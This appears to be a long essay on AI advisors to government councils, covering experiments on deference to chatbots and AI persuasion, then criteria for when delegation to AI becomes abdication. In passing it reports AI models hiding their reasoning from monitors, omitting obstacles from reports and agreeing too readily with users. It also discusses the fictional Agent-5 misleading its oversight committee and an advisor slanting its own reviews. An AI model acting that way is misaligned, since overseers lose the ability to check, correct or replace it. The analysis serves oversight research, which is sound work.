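Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, but most people first think of ten.

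Participants with a chatbot could ask it about any puzzle, and they always typed the final answer themselves. They didn't know that the researchers had set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the chatbot's answer with little or no scrutiny.

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong.

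The 79.8% figure overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot. It covers only the times when they chose to ask, and people who distrusted AI asked less often. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to reach unaided, so some who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Following the chatbot even improved people's results on average. If it was right on half of the puzzles, people with access to it solved about 51%, compared with 46% for those without. On these figures, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. An average gain is good enough for puzzles, but it would not reassure a council for which a single mistake could mean war. People who consulted the chatbot could reject any of its answers, and they rejected about one in five of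 the wrong ones.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right.

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |
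| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The difference between the two columns measures how well people told good advice from bad. With pay and feedback, it grew to about 35 points. People also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. With a 30-second limit, they followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though that could be chance. Refusing a wrong answer didn't help much under that limit either. When the chatbot was wrong, they refused its answer and solved the puzzle 6% of the time, and refused it but still got the puzzle wrong 14% of the time.

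Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested pay with a model that was usually wrong, in an experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, compared with 27% for people without AI. It raised the share who admitted that they didn't know from 3% to 8%, compared with 44% without AI. The two experiments used different questions, but the result suggests that much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment came from feedback. That would be a problem for the council, which has every incentive to be right but may never get feedback on whether it was.

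In the first experiment, people with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher (77%, compared with 65% for those without it), and their confidence didn't reliably fall when they got more wrong answers. Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarises the experiments as suggesting that AI suppresses the sense that something is wrong. People with Quigley's habit of obedience need that sense to know when to break the habit.

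In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, while those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. In the second, about a third of participants used the chatbot once or never, and they solved about as many puzzles as people who had no access to it. Having a chatbot available doesn't seem to impair the judgement of people who rarely or never use it.

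### Advice about values

Unlike the puzzles, the question of how much risk of war an island is worth has no right answer. For questions like that, it makes more sense to ask whether people still have their own reasons for their answers.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a parent chooses between a promotion and more time with the children. Someone who put family first would see advice from three chatbots. One recommended keeping the family time because being present matters. Another gave the same recommendation, but so the parent would stay free for a bigger job offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the extra money would help care for the children.

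When participants chose which chatbot to ask for advice, they picked one that shared their values but disagreed with their preferred decision 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. They seemed to want more than agreement: an advisor that started from their own values but might reach a different conclusion, which is roughly what a good human advisor does. However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so the chatbot that "disagreed" may sometimes have recommended what the person wanted.

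The same preference could help a bad advisor. An AI advisor whose training had biased it towards blockades could still argue for one by citing the danger to sailors' lives, and a council that cared about sailors might trust it more for that. When an advisor can produce reasons for either side in seconds, the fact that it gives reasons the council agrees with is weak evidence that it has the same aims.

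People became more cautious as the AI's role grew. Participants chose to use none of the three 12% of the time when they only wanted to consult a chatbot, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* and found that many would let AI do large parts of a task if they could keep some oversight or the final say. Both findings concern hypothetical tasks. Everyone in Shaw and Nave's experiments had the final say on every answer, but this protected them only a little.

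### What happens in ordinary conversations

Researchers have also looked for loss of agency in ordinary use of AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Anthropic makes Claude, and the two lead authors worked there. The paper counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Deferring to someone counts only if it leads to one of these. Not being disempowered in this sense is close to having agency, understood as choosing for one's own reasons, but it also requires accurate beliefs.

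A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that a user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the chat to say so. The ratings are also rough, because the AI rater came within one step of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a scale with only four steps.

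Those rates are reassuring about typical users, but a head of government wouldn't ask typical questions. Moderate or severe potential appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations about software and in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. Distortions of reality most often concerned what another person was thinking. They usually arose because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed. The next most common cause was that Claude was precise about things nobody could know. The council mainly wants to know what the rival is thinking, and an advisor that puts the risk of war at 1.5% may be offering the same false precision.

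Users mostly asked Claude to judge whether they were in the right or to tell them what to say to a partner, and they seldom pushed back on the answer. Most of those who adopted a false belief and acted on it still held it at the end of the conversation. By contrast, people who sent messages that Claude wrote for them often regretted it straight away, saying things like "it wasn't me". Perhaps people notice steering more easily when the result is quick and personal. But regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to detect such actions, so the contrast may partly come from their method.

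Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. Christiano predicted something similar, worrying that training on what is easy to measure would leave people happier with worse advice. Sharma and colleagues add that some users may want to defer, which isn't a trap if they would still want to after thinking it over.

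### How far AI can move opinions

A chatbot used to persuade people can change their minds more than expert humans can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and an AI system by about 21p.

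The AI systems won mostly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had made things up.

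*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that by deceiving them. Rapid AI advice fits this definition of persuasion awkwardly, because a minister who reads 37 claims in 15 minutes, about what an AI system made in each conversation, can inspect any of them but not all. Limiting the length and pace of briefings might therefore protect a council more than a general instruction to be sceptical, and it fits Bainbridge's advice that a computer should work at a speed its checkers can follow.

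In one experiment, eight weeks of covert AI persuasion changed opinions far less than one openly persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved them by 21.

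Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument about politics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly describes a lack of real-world results to match what AI systems achieve in experiments. Both points are convincing about voters, but less so about a council. Ministers go to their advisor with the question they have to decide, and they read the answer closely because they asked for it. That is much more like the open conversation than the covert one, even if the advisor has a bias they don't know about.

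The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This would help a cabinet that has a year to decide on pension reform, but not a council that votes the same night. A council that consults its advisor every week would hear the argument again before the effect wore off.

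Leaders could also argue back, as Cohen thinks they should with generals, but people seem less inclined to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI system wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They seemed to think arguing was pointless because an AI system's position was fixed. Arguing with an advisor can help test a recommendation even if the advisor never changes its mind, so a council might need to make a habit of it.

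### Whether warnings help

Researchers have tried warning people, with mixed results. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that telling people an AI system would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories, but preventing the system from using evidence and reasoned argument did. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning gave people some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a plain label on a chatbot did little, but showing people the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions reduced its effect on all 60 policy issues tested.

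The last of these is the most useful for governments, which could insist on seeing an advisor's instructions. But instructions show only written attempts to steer the advisor. If an advisor overrates the value of islands because of how its developer trained it, there may be no instruction to disclose.

A warning can also make people reject good advice. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it less persuasive, so the people who resisted were more likely to stay wrong. Resisting persuasion shows good judgement only if people resist bad arguments more than good ones, and experiments that test only one kind of argument can't show whether they do.

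### What an AI advisor may not show

A careful council also needs to see how its AI advisor reached an assessment, whether anything went wrong along the way, and how good the advisor's judgement is. Recent evidence from AI developers and testers is discouraging on all three.

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or monitoring software can check that reasoning for problems. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks other oversight methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. So the council's analysts might read a clear chain of steps from satellite images to a forecast and still not know whether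 those steps produced the forecast.

An advisor can also leave out something the council needs to know. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the new models scored about the same as their predecessor on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in its coding product by adding instructions, so a government could probably reduce them too. Omissions are still hard to catch from the outside. If the advisor couldn't open the morning's images and used yesterday's without saying so, the council couldn't tell from the map.

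Good forecasting doesn't guarantee good judgement. AI systems now forecast about as well as professional forecasters, but they do badly at choosing between research plans. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and had them pick the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, luck could move a score by about ten points in either direction, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. In a November rerun that Sarah Wang describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

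Choosing between research proposals resembles strategy in one important way because nobody can quickly find out who was right. The experts may be wrong about some of the pairs of proposals, so a model could lose points for good judgement. Still, a council that chose its advisor for its forecasting record would have little evidence of how well that advisor ranks plans.

### From volunteers to governments

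The participants in these experiments were mostly recruited online or through a university, and they worked alone for a few dollars on questions whose answers didn't affect them. None of the experiments tested a cabinet or a general staff. Ministers have more at stake, know more about the subject, and have staff who can check the advice for them.

An earlier experiment, published in 2024 by the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, used a task closer to national security, although its participants were no closer to that field. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with help from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A minister who has used a chatbot for a few months may therefore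 be at more risk of over-relying on AI than one who has never used one.

Kahn has since argued that armed forces are unusually well placed to deal with the problem, because they can use testing, rigorous training and doctrine to control how their members use a system. That seems right about operators who use the same tool every day, but heads of government are harder to train, and few would want to be tested.

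Unlike the volunteers, doctors in research cited by Wheeler and colleagues accepted parts of an AI system's treatment recommendation and rejected or put off others. But a study cited by Shaw and Nave found signs that doctors who used AI during colonoscopies had become worse at the work without it. In Hackenburg's experiments, knowing about an issue gave people only modest protection against persuasion by AI. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 points among less-informed ones.

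A council also has several members, which could help or hurt depending on its rules. Suppose five members judge independently, and each rejects bad advice 20.2% of the time and good advice 7.3% of the time, the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

| Rule | Bad advice it catches | Good advice it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| One member decides alone | 20% | 7% |
| The majority decides | 6% | Under 1% |
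| Any member can demand a check | 68% | 32% |

A majority vote is worse than a single member at catching bad advice, because the doubters are usually outvoted. If any one member can demand a check, the council catches about two-thirds of the bad advice, provided the check can find the fault, but it also checks a third of the good advice. With the rejection rates that Shaw and Nave found with pay and feedback, this rule would catch 94% of the bad advice and delay 33% of the good. Real members would all have read the same briefing, so their judgments wouldn't be independent and the council would catch less of the bad advice than this.

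A government could measure its own rates by putting deliberately wrong recommendations into crisis exercises and counting how many its ministers reject.

A government's biggest advantage over a volunteer with a chatbot is probably that it has rival sources to check the advice against. An ambassador may have heard something that contradicts the advisor, and the navy may have its own estimate of where the ships are. But these checks work only while the sources stay separate. If the embassy, the navy and the intelligence service all draft their reports with the same AI system, the council may mistake that system's opinion for three independent ones.

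## Where does delegation become abdication?

Delegation becomes abdication when whoever handed over the decisions no longer directs or judges them and can't take them back. A council can't tell whether it has abdicated from how often it approves its AI advisor's recommendations. It has to look at how it set up the arrangement and what it could still do to change it.

The definition suggests what to look for. To direct decisions, a principal has to set the delegate's goal and scope. To judge them, it needs evidence that the delegate doesn't control, both about particular decisions and about whether to keep the delegate at all. To recover them, it has to be able to refuse or revoke. The endorsement reply adds a choice at the start, and people who write about government usually add that somebody must answer for the results. That makes six candidate conditions:

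1. **Knowing choice:** the principal chose to delegate, knew what it was delegating and had a live alternative.
2. **Goal and scope:** the principal set both.
3. **Outside judgement:** the principal can judge results by means that the delegate doesn't control.
4. **Recovery:** the principal can refuse or revoke in time and at a bearable cost.
5. **Independent renewal:** the principal doesn't rely on the delegate's own advice when it renews the mandate.
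6. **Answerability:** a human remains answerable for the results.

These conditions all sound reasonable, but each is necessary only if every principal that fails it has abdicated. One clear exception is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary.

### Looking for exceptions

Handing over control without a free choice isn't necessarily abdication. A man unconscious after a car crash doesn't choose to have surgery and has no alternative, but he hasn't abdicated control of his health, because he can take it back when he wakes up. A newly elected government is in a similar position when it inherits a central bank it never voted for. These cases weaken one part of the trap argument, since pressure from rivals can make a delegation regrettable without making it an abdication.

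Knowledge of the delegation is much harder to do without. The Lion Air pilots could not direct, judge or take back a task when they didn't know that MCAS was doing it. A principal may find out late, as the man in hospital does, but must do so while it can still act.

Delegating without abdicating seems to require some limit on the delegate's scope, while a precise goal is helpful but not essential. Parents who let their daughter plan the family's Saturday may set no goal, but they haven't abdicated, because she has forty dollars to spend and the day ends at bedtime. A clear goal isn't enough if the scope is unlimited, since a delegate told only to "keep the island" could do almost anything. In *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke gives the example of an officer who can order a soldier to walk up to the mouth of a cannon but can't take a penny from him. The officer's power over the soldier's life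 is nearly absolute, but it covers only what the army needs in order to fight.

Most patients can't check a surgeon's work, but other people can. Suppose 2% of patients usually die after a certain operation, and one surgeon loses 12 patients out of 200. The chance of a surgeon of ordinary skill losing that many or more is less than one in a thousand, so a hospital that keeps count has good reason to investigate. None of the 12 families could have detected this pattern from a single death. The principal therefore doesn't have to do the checking, as long as the people who do it don't depend on the delegate and the principal hears what they find.

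A council has far fewer cases to count. Ten allied governments with the same advisor, each facing one serious crisis every five years, could pool two cases a year if they were willing to share their secrets. Outside judgement seems necessary only when the mandate is broad or lasting enough for the delegate to do serious harm. It doesn't matter that a couple who toss a coin to choose a restaurant can't say whether they got the better one.

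A principal can give up the right to revoke a mandate for a while without abdicating, if the mandate ends by itself and the principal can live with the worst result in the meantime. Ulysses can't revoke his order while the Sirens are singing, but his crew unties him once they pass the island. Two companies that agree to binding arbitration can't pull out when the hearing goes badly, but the arbitrator settles only that one dispute. Mill's example of a person who sells himself into slavery differs because the arrangement has no end date.

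The faster a delegate can do lasting damage, the faster the principal needs to be able to revoke its authority. A legislature might take a year to change a central bank's mandate, which is tolerable because a bad interest rate usually does its harm over months and a later rate change can undo part of that harm. Authority to launch missiles needs to be revocable much faster.

A dentist who tells a patient to come back in six months is advising him to keep using her services. Patients accept this because they would notice a toothache and could go to another dentist. A delegate's advice about its own renewal is harmless when the principal has another way to judge the delegate. Independent renewal is therefore a special case of outside judgement, but it needs separate attention because wrongly renewing a delegate allows all its other mistakes to continue.

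In many countries, jurors give no reasons for their verdicts, and nobody can punish them for an honest one. A state that uses juries still hasn't abdicated responsibility for justice, because legislators answer for the jury system. So somebody should answer for the arrangement, but not necessarily for each decision. This applies to ministers because they decide for other people, but a woman who lets an app manage her own savings need not answer to anyone.

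Answerability can also be nearly worthless. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind's Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", which means putting a human into a process to take the blame without giving her meaningful control over the outcome. A minister who signs an assessment she can't judge may be in this position.

Given these exceptions, a principal seems to need four things to avoid abdication: knowledge of what it has delegated, a limit on scope, some outside judgement wherever the delegate could do serious harm, and either a way to take back the decision or an early end date. Free choice, an available alternative and a precise goal help but aren't required. A government also needs someone who is accountable for the arrangement.

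### A matter of degree

Even the necessary conditions come in degrees, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A council could reasonably accept poor checks on a one-day mandate over one patrol boat, but the same checks would be reckless for a permanent mandate over the navy. A fixed threshold for abdication, such as a number of analysts or a percentage of approvals, would be artificial.

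Delegation becomes abdication roughly when the principal can no longer notice and repair a failing condition. If a council lets its analysts go, realizes this was a mistake and starts hiring new ones, it has delegated badly. It has abdicated if its members can't tell that they need analysts, or couldn't train any before the rival takes the island. The line is blurry, because rebuilding a staff might take two months or twenty years. But the council can still ask every year how long it would need before it could manage without the advisor, and what it might lose in the meantime.

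A council can cross that line without noticing, because the ability to judge is often what it has lost.

### Four cases compared

The principal is the legislature in the central bank case, the Kaiser and his chancellor in the German case, and the pilots in the 737 MAX case. The last column describes the Oversight Committee in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, after Agent-5 arrives.

| Condition | Central bank | Germany, 1914 | 737 MAX | *AI 2027* committee |
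|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing choice | Yes | Partly: leaders approved the planning but not knowingly the loss of an eastern option | No: nobody told the pilots about MCAS | Partly: the members voted to carry on, but Agent-5 then misled them |
| Goal and scope | Mostly, though emergencies stretched the scope | Weak: the staff chose which wars to prepare for | No | On paper |
| Outside judgement | Yes, from public statistics and outside economists | Weak: only the staff made war plans | Not during the flight | No: Agent-5 manages the evidence |
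| Recovery | Yes, but slowly | Partly: the Kaiser could halt a division but not redirect the army | Hardly: the crews didn't know what they were fighting | On paper |
| Independent renewal | Mostly | Partly: the Kaiser could replace the chief of staff but not easily assess his plans | No: Boeing employees did some of the regulator's checking | No |
| Answerability | Yes | Weak: the Kaiser faced no voters | Yes, but only after the crashes | On paper |

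The columns shouldn't be added up into a score. Germany's leaders did poorly on several conditions, but they gave away most of their choice about where to fight, not whether to fight. The pilots didn't abdicate in the ordinary sense, because other people had given away some of the pilots' control without telling them.

The committee fares worst, even though it has more formal powers than the pilots. It can't judge Agent-5, so it has no reason to use its right to revoke and can't tell when something needs repair. Without outside judgement, the other conditions may have no practical effect.

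The table is weak evidence that the conditions are the right ones, because these cases helped suggest them and one of the four is fiction. The conditions will be more useful if they also help with a case whose outcome isn't yet known.

### One recommendation on one night

In the council example, the members have six hours to respond to the rival's ships, and the AI system recommends raising the alert. They know they are relying on the system. They could instead decide from the few images their own analysts can read, though that is a poor alternative. They set the goal if they decided beforehand how much risk of war the island was worth. They can compare the assessment with what the ambassador and the navy report. They can vote to reject the recommendation, and they will have to answer for the result.

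If nobody on the council read past the first page before approving the recommendation, the approval would be negligent, and the advisor would have real authority over that decision. But it wouldn't be an abdication, because the council could still demand better analysis next time, hire people to do it, or stop using the advisor. This is a problem for the trap argument, which concludes that leaders have lost control because the advisor decides. A principal can lose real authority over one decision and still control whether that happens again.

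The exception is a recommendation whose results nobody can undo, because six hours of relying on the advisor could lead to a war that lasts for years. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it or deleting a database, and want stricter controls on the latter. The council could likewise spend most of its six hours on whatever would be hardest to undo. A quick look may be enough for an alert, which the council can cancel by morning. If the advisor had recommended sinking the leading ship, the members should have been much slower to agree, whatever they thought of the advisor's record.

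### Responses authorised in advance

Now suppose the council meets in January, when nothing is happening, and authorises an AI system to respond on its own if the rival's warships come within 50 miles of the island. The system may raise the alert and send ships to block the way, but it may not fire. It is no longer just an advisor, because it will act without a vote.

In some respects this is a smaller surrender than approving advice in a crisis, though it sounds like a bigger one. The members have weeks to argue about how much risk the island is worth. They can question admirals, consult diplomats and rule out whole kinds of response. The endorsement reply is most convincing here, because the members may end up with more influence over what happens than they would have if they were voting at two in the morning on a recommendation they can't check.

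The council still has to be able to stop what it has started. Suppose it needs 90 minutes to assemble and vote, and its ships need three hours to reach the blocking position. It could then vote to recall them with 90 minutes to spare, but it couldn't meet in time to stop a missile that lands in ten minutes. So the council could reasonably authorise the voyage in advance and keep the decision to launch a missile for itself. Recalling the ships wouldn't undo everything, since the rival might already have reacted to seeing them leave port.

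The trigger is another problem, because a system that acts on its own map of the ships will also act on the map's mistakes. If the map produces a false alarm in 2% of months, the chance of at least one in two years is about 38%. The council could also require confirmation from a coastal radar that the system doesn't control. If the radar gives a false alarm in 3% of months, and the two err independently, the chance that both do so in the same month at some point in two years is at most about 1.4%. But if each also misses 5% of real approaches, requiring both means missing nearly 10% of them. The council shouldn't leave the system to decide which kind of mistake is worse, because that is a value judgment.

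The council should also put an end date on the authorisation, because in January its members can imagine warships but perhaps not a crowd of fishing boats with soldiers hidden on board. If the authorisation lapsed after three months, the council would have to consider regularly whether it still fits the dangers.

### When small steps add up

A council might let its AI advisor map ships' positions in the first year, list possible responses in the second and rank them in the third. It might then drop the navy's separate estimate because the advisor's is better, and later the embassy's for the same reason. The members approve every step after a proper discussion. After six years, the council depends entirely on one AI system, although nobody proposed that it should.

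This kind of drift needs explaining. If someone with consistent preferences prefers B to A and C to B, she should also prefer C to A. So a council with consistent preferences that fully understood each step would also endorse their combined result.

Each delegation may weaken the council's oversight too little for members to notice, while the time it saves them is obvious. Suppose the council would catch 60% of bad recommendations at the start, and each new delegation cuts that share by a twentieth of its current value. No step lowers it by more than 3 percentage points, but after 20 steps the council would catch about 21.5%.

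Safeguards can also back each other up, so that each one looks dispensable. If the navy, the embassy and the intelligence service each independently miss 20% of the advisor's mistakes, together they catch 99.2%. Removing any one of them would lower that rate by only 3.2 points. If three departments each consider cutting one of these safeguards and assume the other two will stay, all three may go ahead. They would expect the rate to fall by about 10 points in total, but it would fall by all 99.2.

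Finally, the majority may change from one vote to the next. Suppose a three-member council votes on three steps, each of which gives two members a gain of 1 and the third a loss of 3, with a different loser each time. Every step passes 2–1, but by the end each member has gained 2 and lost 3, so all of them are worse off than when they started. They would have unanimously rejected the three steps as a package.

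American judges recently disagreed about whether permissible delegations can add up to a forbidden one. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make telecoms companies fund subsidised phone and internet services, and the commission relies on a private company to project the costs. A lower court held that the combination violated the Constitution even if neither delegation did so alone. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan distinguished an earlier case about an official whom the president could remove only through other officials, who were themselves hard to remove. She reasoned that those two layers of protection limited the same power and each made the other worse, while the two delegations in the FCC's case did not.

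Her distinction was about constitutional law, but it is useful for drift too. Delegating both the ship map and the pension forecasts is probably no riskier than the two delegations considered separately. Dropping the navy's estimate and then the embassy's is more dangerous, because both cuts weaken the same ability to catch the advisor's mistakes. A council should therefore review together the delegations that depend on the same safeguard. It could also give them the same expiry date, so that members have to vote on them as a package. Members could then compare the result with the original arrangement as well as last year's. Tomašev and colleagues suggest something similar for AI systems that act on people's behalf. They want organisations to express permissions as code, so that they can audit the combined effect of many small grants.

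Asking whether the council would have accepted the whole package on the first day is too strict a test. A woman who would never have agreed to emigrate for thirty years may take a job abroad for one year, renew it, marry and be glad that she stayed. She has learned things along the way that she couldn't have known at the start. Her choices remain her own because she can still judge her life there and could go home, even if that becomes harder every year. A better test for the council is likewise whether it can still judge the package and could reverse it.

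### When the advisor reviews itself

Suppose the council reviews its advisor every year, and the advisor writes the review. At first the members think the advisor is equally likely to be good or bad. They also think a good advisor would report a successful year 90% of the time, and a bad advisor would do so 50% of the time. After ten favourable reviews, they should be 99.7% sure that the advisor is good.

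But if a bad advisor would write a favourable review just as often as a good one, the ten reviews provide no evidence. The chance is still even, so the council has no basis for having become nearly certain.

This can happen even if the advisor is honest. Suppose it overestimates how aggressive the rival is. It recommends an alert, the rival's ships turn back, and in its review it counts this as a success for deterrence. If the ships were only on exercise, the same error has distorted both the advice and the review. An admission of failure is usually more informative, because few faults would lead an advisor to report a failure that didn't happen. The council can therefore learn something from the failures an advisor reports in its own review, even if it should ignore the successes.

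Outside audits work better. Suppose a good advisor passes an independent audit 90% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time. Starting from an even chance, the council would be about 85% sure an advisor is good after three passes, but only about 17% sure if the advisor failed the first audit. But audit results can be wrong. If the council dismissed an advisor after any failure, a bad one would have only a 3% chance of lasting through five years of annual audits, but a good one would have a 41% chance of being dismissed in that time. The council would probably do better to treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate.

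The most important figure in the review may be a risk that nobody can observe. For example, an advisor could estimate that the council has a 4% chance of losing the island next year if it keeps the advisor and a 12% chance if it doesn't. Members who believe this will renew the mandate however uneasy they feel, but they can't test either number from the review itself. A crisis exercise without the advisor would at least give them some direct evidence of how much worse they would do, and would keep their own skills in use.

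Somebody also has to choose the auditor, and a busy council might ask the advisor to recommend one. If the auditor is a second AI system, it might share the first one's faults. The checking has to end with things people can observe for themselves, such as aerial photographs of the ships. Legislatures can check central banks fairly easily because a separate statistical office measures inflation. For strategic advice they would have to build something similar, and it would cover only part of what the advisor does.

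An expiry date helps only if the council gets independent evidence before it votes. A mandate that the council renews every year on the strength of the advisor's report is permanent in practice. The same problem arises when an advisor helps to choose its replacement, as when Agent-4 designs Agent-5 in *AI 2027*.

### Locke and the "intelligible principle"

Locke set a much stricter rule for legislatures, arguing that they can't transfer the power to make laws to anyone because the people gave it to them only "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". His argument takes into account whose decision the principal is giving away, which the six conditions don't. A woman who hands her savings to an app risks only her own money, but ministers hold their power on other people's behalf, so their free and informed choice may not be enough to justify passing it on.

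Taken literally, Locke's rule allows a legislature to follow an AI system's recommendation, because the legislature still passes the law itself. It would also let the people choose a constitution that gave lawmaking to AI systems, since Locke thought that only the people could decide where to place that power. Because the rule only covers who may delegate, people could follow it perfectly and still be unable to take the decision back afterwards.

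American courts use a milder rule. Congress may give an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle", which means making clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. This is close to the condition about goal and scope. In practice, almost any statute passes. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under it, both in 1935.

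The challengers in the FCC case wanted a stricter test for taxes that would require a cap or a fixed rate. The Supreme Court answered that an agency can have boundless power even under a numerical limit, and that limits in words can be tight. The law required the commission to raise "sufficient" money, and the court read this as both a minimum and a maximum because the law also described which services to fund and for whom. A council that relies on numerical rules can likewise leave an AI advisor with too much power. A 2% limit on the risk of war, for example, restricts very little if the advisor also estimates the risk.

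The case also directly concerned advice, because the challengers complained that the commission merely rubber-stamped the private company's projections. The court held that this didn't matter as long as the projections couldn't take effect without the commission's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Kagan gave a good reason not to judge the commission by how often it approves the projections. The two bodies might settle their disagreements informally before the company publishes its figures, or the company's job might be so narrow that there is little to correct.

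That reasoning suits a company that estimates costs under detailed rules, but it would be much less reassuring if applied to an advisor that ranks responses to a naval crisis. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked for formal authority and found it. A council could meet the same legal standard by approving everything without reading it.

### Two proposals written for AI

Tomašev and colleagues address what the American test leaves out. Their framework is mainly about AI systems that hand tasks to each other or to people, but much of it also applies to advice. They propose delegating a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise breaking it into smaller pieces until each can be verified. If the principal lacks the expertise to check the result, a trusted third party can do it, as with the surgeon.

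Dividing the assessment into smaller questions works well for part of the council's problem. The council can separately check where the ships are, how fast they are moving and when they will arrive. But it cannot verify how the rival would have reacted to a blockade that never happened, however finely it divides the question. For that part, it has to rely on a narrower mandate, a reversible response or its own judgement.

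The framework also includes automatic "circuit breakers", which would cancel a system's permissions if its reputation dropped suddenly or it behaved suspiciously. Long chains of delegation would have "liability firebreaks", points where a system must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for renewed authority. Asking a human seems the more useful option for governments, since nobody knows what it would mean for an AI system to accept liability for a war.

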